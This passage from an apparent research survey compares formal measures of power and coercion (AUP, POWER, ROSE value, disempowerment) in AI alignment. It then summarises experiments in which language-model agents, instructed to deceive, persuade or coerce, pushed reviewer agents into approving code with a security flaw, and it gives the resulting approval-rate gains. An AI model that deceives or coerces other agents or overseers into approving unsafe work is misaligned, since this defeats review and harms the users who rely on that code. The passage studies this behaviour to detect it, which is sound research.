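This measure can detect losses that AUP would miss, such as when a bystander can still reach a place only because someone else moves the obstacles. But it also handles threats poorly. Yang and colleagues calculate the mutual information from how people actually behave instead of taking the maximum. If Alice always pays, her actions never vary, so her score is 0 bits whether she is a frightened victim or a satisfied customer. If she pays 76 per cent of the time, as in graded refusal, her score is about 0.8 bits. The simulations also gave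 the user and the bystander fixed ways of behaving, so the bystander could not adapt to the assistant's actions, as a target must for a threat to work.

Extending the original measures to several agents does not remove the problem. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula for empowerment does not extend directly to agents that interact. For example, Alice's influence on the field depends on how Bob responds to her. Stavrianos worked with Turner on extending POWER to multiplayer games. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss. Once Alice and Bob have agreed to Share, dividing the total of 10 is a constant-sum game. Every extra unit Bob gets leaves Alice with one less, whether he haggles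 for it or threatens her, so scarcity alone does not show that he coerced her.

The approaches differ in what an evaluator has to supply:

| Approach | Other people's utilities | Default | Model of responses | Choice of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract what harmful options earn | Needed | Needed to decide which options are harmful | Needed, including who can commit | Needed, in the form of a bargaining solution |
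| Ignore destruction by using the ROSE value | Needed | Not needed for the score, but needed to measure possible harm | Assumes that whoever moves second does what is best for itself | The formula makes the choice |
| Remove other people's responses | Needed only to identify harm | What the agent does when nobody can respond | Needed to decide which responses to remove | Not needed with one agent and one target |
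| Heitzig and Potham's human power | Replaced by a list of possible goals | Not needed | Needed, with fixed beliefs about other people | Avoided by fixing those beliefs |
| Yang and colleagues' disempowerment | Not needed | The reference assistant | Needed, with fixed behaviour | Avoided by fixing that behaviour |

The measures that need no information about people's utilities are easier to apply, but they give Bob's threat and his offer the same score. To detect coercion, an evaluator must estimate what the other party values, even if the estimate is only a list of outcomes that almost anyone would want to avoid.

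### Coercion between AI agents

Most definitions of coercion in AI research are given in words rather than math, and they raise the same questions about defaults. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) follows Nozick in defining coercion as using force, or threatening to make another party worse off, to restrict what that party chooses. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses a definition under which coercion leaves the target only one acceptable choice. The second definition would cover Bob's threat to Wreck, but it could also cover a company that sells the only drug that can save a patient's life.

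In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) define coercion between AI agents as changing a target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. They count anything an agent would try to avoid as a cost, such as failing its task or receiving a bad performance report, so the definition does not require AI agents to have feelings. They also cite a forthcoming paper by Karbing, Torr and Hammond on how language models distinguish threats from offers.

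In their main experiments, one language-model agent asked another, the reviewer, to approve something it should have rejected, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. Telling it to coerce raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. After a threat, reviewers who rejected the request named the coercion 80 per cent of the time. Reviewers who approved it never gave the threat as their reason, so some of them may have been responding to the arguments that came with it.

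In another experiment, two agents negotiated a meeting time. Agents that the researchers told to coerce got their preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.7 per cent without the instruction. But 44.7 per cent of the coercive runs ended without a meeting, which left both sides worse off, so coercion gained little on average. Because the agents were following instructions, these results don't show how often agents would choose to coerce.

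A formal test would be useful for ambiguous cases. Anthropic's Claude models almost never made explicit threats, but in the code-review experiment they sometimes used a tool that Smith and colleagues had classed as punitive. They almost always used it to record that the review was blocking a software release, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge is a routine step and "at most ambiguously coercive". Hiding the record from the reviewer, so that the reviewer could not respond to it, could help to settle whether the agents were using it coercively. If they recorded the delay just as often, they were probably reporting a fact, but if they recorded it only when the reviewer could see it, they were probably using it as pressure.
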